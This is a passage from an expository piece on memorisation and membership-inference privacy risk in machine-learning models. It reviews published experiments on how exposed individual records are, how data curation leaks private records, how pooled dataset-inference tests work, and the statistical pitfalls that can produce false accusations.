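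Feldman's model is deliberately simple, and according to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), it is unclear how well such results carry over to typical datasets. Feldman and Zhang (2020) ran the best direct test in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*. They trained 4,000 models on random 70% subsets of CIFAR-100's 50,000 training images, then compared the models trained on each image with those trained without it. The memorization score, mem, was at least 0.25 for 18,099 images.

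They also looked for memorised images that helped the model classify a particular test image. Removing 964 of these from the training set lowered accuracy by about 2.5 percentage points, roughly as much as removing 11,000 random images. This is strong evidence that memorisation can improve accuracy, although the training and test images with the strongest links were mostly near-duplicate photographs. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorising rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of features.

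A developer can protect these records by accepting a less accurate model. Differential privacy with a small ε prevents a model from memorising individual labels. But accuracy drops most for small subgroups, so the patients who stand to gain the most privacy may also receive the worst predictions.

### How quickly the most exposed record becomes safer

Tobaben and colleagues measured the risk to individual records on Patch Camelyon, the two-class set of pathology images. They trained 257 models and attacked each one using the other 256 as reference models to get a TPR for each image at an FPR of 10%. They then fitted the decline in membership advantage as the number of examples per class, S, increased.

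| Records measured | Slope in S | Increase in S for a tenfold fall in advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Three quantiles of individual risk | −0.48 to −0.57 | 57 to 122 times |
| Single most exposed record | −0.27 | about 5,000 times |
| Single most exposed record, S of at least 32,768 | −0.35 | about 750 times |

The quantiles fell at about the rate that the square-root law predicts for an average record, where a tenfold drop takes 100 times as much data. The most exposed record's vulnerability fell much more slowly. By extrapolation, Tobaben and colleagues estimate that this record would need 7 million examples per class for its TPR to fall to the differential privacy limit for ε = 1 at an FPR of 10%, while the average record would need 160. For ε = 0.5, they estimate that the most exposed record would need 260 million.

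The figure of 7 million is very uncertain because it is about a hundred times the size of the largest training set tested. If the steeper slope of −0.35 applied from 32,768 examples per class upwards, the figure would be roughly 2 million.

The simplified classifier that stores one average per class also gives a reason to expect the decline to speed up. In this classifier, a record's signal-to-noise ratio is k/√S, and k is large for unusual records. The table compares two hypothetical records at an FPR of 10%.

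| Examples per class | TPR, typical record (k = 10) | TPR, unusual record (k = 500) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 16.7% | 100% |
| 10,000 | 11.9% | 100% |
| 100,000 | 10.6% | 62% |
| 1,000,000 | 10.2% | 22% |

Both records follow the square-root law, but the unusual one starts so far above the level needed to identify it with certainty that the first tenfold increase in data makes no visible difference. A line fitted across the flat part of its curve would underestimate how quickly its exposure falls later.

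The maximum could also stay high because a larger training set is more likely to include a very unusual record. The most exposed person may therefore change as the set grows. Measurement error can raise the measured maximum too. Each TPR is estimated from roughly 128 models trained on the image, and chance alone would push the highest of 100,000 such estimates more than ten percentage points above the true value. An experiment of this size could not reliably confirm that the most exposed record had reached the ε = 1 limit.

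The experiment covers just one dataset and models in which only the final layer was new. Tobaben and colleagues cite Feldman and Zhang for the view that fine-tuned models memorise much less than models trained from scratch. When Feldman and Zhang retrained only the final layer, 38 images had a mem of at least 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they trained the whole model. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the fixed layers had already been trained on all the CIFAR-100 images, including those not used to retrain the final layer. The result suggests that most memorisation happens in the earlier layers, but it does not show how much a model pre-trained on other data would memorise.

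### Systems that do not average their records

The square-root law depends on averaging. *Curation Leaks* (Wahdany, Jagielski and colleagues, 2026) compares a data curation method that averages records with one that doesn't. In data curation, a developer uses a small private dataset to choose useful examples from a large public pool, then trains a model on those examples. The attacker wants to know whether a record was in the private set, which the model never trains on.

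The image-based method scores each public image by its similarity to the closest private image. Suppose Anna's scan has a similarity of 0.93 to some public image, and the next closest private scan has 0.88. The public image scores 0.93 if Anna's scan is in the private set and 0.88 if it is not. With Anna's scan in the set, adding a million other scans leaves the score at 0.93 unless one of them is closer to the public image, in which case Anna's scan no longer affects the score.

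Each private image is therefore either exposed or almost completely hidden. With a public pool of 12.8 million images, 98.28% of the private images from Patch Camelyon and 34.16% of those from STL-10, a set of everyday photographs, were not the closest match to any public image. Wahdany and colleagues found that images with some influence remained exposed at every private set size they tested. A larger set can shield a greater share of its images, but the remaining ones are no harder to identify. Overall attack success fell as the private set grew on CIFAR-10 and stayed nearly constant on STL-10.

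The other method, TRAK, scores each public image by its average usefulness to all the private records. Attacks on models built with TRAK became much weaker as the private set grew, as expected, because each record then contributes less to the average.

Deleting the exposed images did not solve the problem, because the second closest image then determines the score and becomes exposed instead. Differential privacy worked better. At ε = 10, it reduced the true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate from 98.4% to 1.1% for the image-based method with 1,000 private CIFAR-10 images.

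### Individual texts in language models

Hayes and colleagues also examined the risk to individual texts, using a 140-million-parameter model trained for one pass on about 7 million texts. LiRA identified texts from late in training more often than earlier ones, whose effect on the model had partly faded. The most exposed texts also tended to be longer and contain more rare words.

But identifying the exposed texts was hard. LiRA's probability of correctly identifying a given member had an average standard deviation of 0.143 between runs, and for many texts the mean was close to 0.5. If a text's probability is normally distributed with a mean of 0.55 and that standard deviation, it falls below 0.5 in about 36% of runs. The published version of the study, *Exploring the Limits of Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025), describes many of the attack's decisions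 as statistically indistinguishable from a coin flip.

Some texts can still be exposed despite this instability, because an attacker targets one released model, and a text may leave a clear trace in that model even if another training run would have hidden it. A developer therefore has to test several training runs, as with LiRA on CIFAR-10. Benchmarks rarely measure this variation. Shi and colleagues, for example, ran their attacks with one random seed and did not retrain the target models, so their error estimates cover the choice of test texts but not randomness in the attacks or in training.

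Even LiRA's most confident predictions were often wrong. Of the 1,000 texts it ranked as most likely to be members, 713 were members. Half of the tested texts were members, so the odds of membership in the top 1,000 were about 2.5 times those in a random selection. If only 1% of the tested texts had been members, the same odds ratio would mean that about 2.4% of the top-ranked texts were members.

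Hayes and colleagues then checked whether an attacker could make the model reproduce these texts. They gave it the first 50 tokens of each text and calculated the probability that it would continue with the next 50. None of the 713 could be extracted in practice, since even the easiest member would take more than 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. An attacker may therefore be able to confirm that a document they already have was in the training set without being able to obtain one they have never seen.

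### Repeated records

That result mostly concerns texts that the model saw once. Repetition makes a text easier to identify and extract, and it can undo the protection of a large training set. In the hospital's published averages, c identical copies of a record shift the attacker's score c times as far, while the noise stays about the same. This makes the signal-to-noise ratio c times as high, so ten copies in a dataset of a million are as exposed as one copy in a dataset of 10,000. Banaei and colleagues found a similar proportional effect in a language model for the papers they repeated.

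Copies can also hide memorisation from an audit. Suppose Anna's file appears ten times because she visited ten clinics. Removing one copy hardly changes the model, so mem is close to zero for every copy, even though removing all ten would change the model a lot. An audit that adds and removes each row independently would rate Anna as safe. To measure her risk, the hospital has to add or remove all her records together.

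Similar records from different people have the opposite effect. If nine other patients have the same rare condition, the model can learn the pattern from them and is less likely to memorise Anna's file. The hospital therefore cannot tell from a count of near-matches whether a person is protected unless it knows whose records they are.

### Combining evidence from many texts

A person or organisation may also have many different texts in a training set, each too weakly exposed to identify on its own. An attacker can combine them in a single test of whether the model trained on that source. In this test, often called dataset inference, the attacker computes a membership score for each text and checks whether the average is higher than for comparable texts that the model did not train on.

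Suppose training raises a text's score by δ standard deviations on average. If the scores are independent, the average of k scores varies √k times less than a single score, so the signal-to-noise ratio grows from δ to δ√k. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, the AUC for telling a used source from an unused one is

AUC = Φ(δ√k / √2)

The table applies this formula to two weak attacks.

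| Texts combined (k) | AUC if a single text gives 0.51 | AUC if a single text gives 0.53 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| 100 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| 1,000 | 0.79 | 0.99 |
| 10,000 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Even if an attack seems useless on single texts, an attacker can thus use it to tell almost certainly whether a developer trained on texts from a large collection. The attacker still doesn't know which texts the developer used. But when one person wrote the whole collection, such as years of forum posts, knowing that some of it was used may be enough to violate their privacy.

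In *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) tested this on Pythia models, using the Pile's training split as members and its other splits as non-members. They combined several simple scores for each paragraph, then compared the paragraphs in a document or collection with known non-members. The table gives AUCs for the 6.9-billion-parameter model. The last column applies the formula above to 500 independent paragraphs.

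| Source | One paragraph | One document | 500 documents | Formula, 500 paragraphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers from arXiv | 0.528 | 0.697 | 0.943 | 0.94 |
| Wikipedia | 0.523 | 0.560 | 0.844 | 0.90 |
| Hacker News | 0.511 | 0.513 | 0.709 | 0.73 |

The results for collections match the formula closely, but part of the agreement may be due to chance. The AUC for Hacker News had a standard deviation of 0.34 across five runs. Puerto and colleagues had too few non-members to build many separate collections, so they drew 1,000 overlapping ones from the same documents. Any chance difference between the available members and non-members therefore reappeared in every collection.

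Pooling also failed on some sources. With 500 documents, the AUC was 0.497 on GitHub and about 0.55 on legal opinions and general web pages. Puerto and colleagues conclude that pooling works if the AUC for single paragraphs is above about 0.51 and there is enough text. The 0.51 figure is better read as a practical limit for collections of a few hundred documents than as a real threshold, because in the formula a weaker signal only requires more texts.

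Membership inference needs far fewer texts when the model has been fine-tuned. After Puerto and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model further on Wikipedia articles, the attack's AUC exceeded 0.9 on collections of 100 articles. On another model, fine-tuned to answer questions, the AUC rose from 0.793 for single questions to 0.993 for sets of 20.

In *Membership and Dataset Inference Attacks on Large Audio Generative Models*, Proboszcz, Korszun and colleagues (2025) asked how many samples a pooled test needs to show, at a 1% significance level, that a model was trained on a collection of audio.

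| Model | Training data | Best AUC on one sample | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TANGO | 46,000 clips | 0.71 | 20 |
| FIGARO | 176,000 music files | 0.52 | 300 |
| AudioLDM2 | 29,500 hours | 0.55 | 300 |
| AudioGen | 4,000 hours | 0.55 | 900 |

TANGO was by far the easiest to test, probably because of its small training set. But training set size does not explain the other results. AudioLDM2 was trained on about seven times as many hours of audio as AudioGen, yet testing it took a third as many samples. The two models also differ in design, and AudioLDM2 has about five times as many parameters. Proboszcz and colleagues note that most of these tests need more samples than one artist is likely to have, though a record company could supply them.

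### When pooled tests fail

A pooled test needs unused texts that resemble the suspected ones in every way except membership, because combining texts amplifies any other difference just as it amplifies leakage. Suppose an author's unpublished drafts score 0.05 standard deviations lower than their published work for reasons unrelated to training. If the author compares equal numbers of each, using a test meant to make false accusations 1% of the time, the actual rate will exceed 1% and will rise with the number of texts.

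| Published texts and drafts, each | Actual false accusation rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 2.4% |
| 1,000 | 11% |
| 10,000 | 89% |

With 10,000 texts, the author would probably accuse a developer who had used none of them. Puerto and colleagues suggest that data owners could use material they filtered out when cleaning their collections. But rejected material probably differs from what the owner kept, and that kind of difference causes false accusations. A random sample that the owner set aside before publishing anything would be much better evidence.

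The square-root growth also requires the scores to be independent, and they are unlikely to be for texts by one author or about one subject. If every pair of scores has a correlation of 0.01, 1,000 texts provide as much evidence as 91 independent ones, and adding more texts can never raise that number above 100. A test that ignores the correlation will overstate the strength of the evidence, even if the two groups of texts are otherwise comparable.

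Finally, the developer may have used only part of the source. If a tenth of an author's texts were in the training set, the average shift is a tenth as large as it would be if all of them were, and the author needs about 100 times as many texts to detect it. A negative result from a pooled test is therefore weak evidence that the developer used none of the texts.
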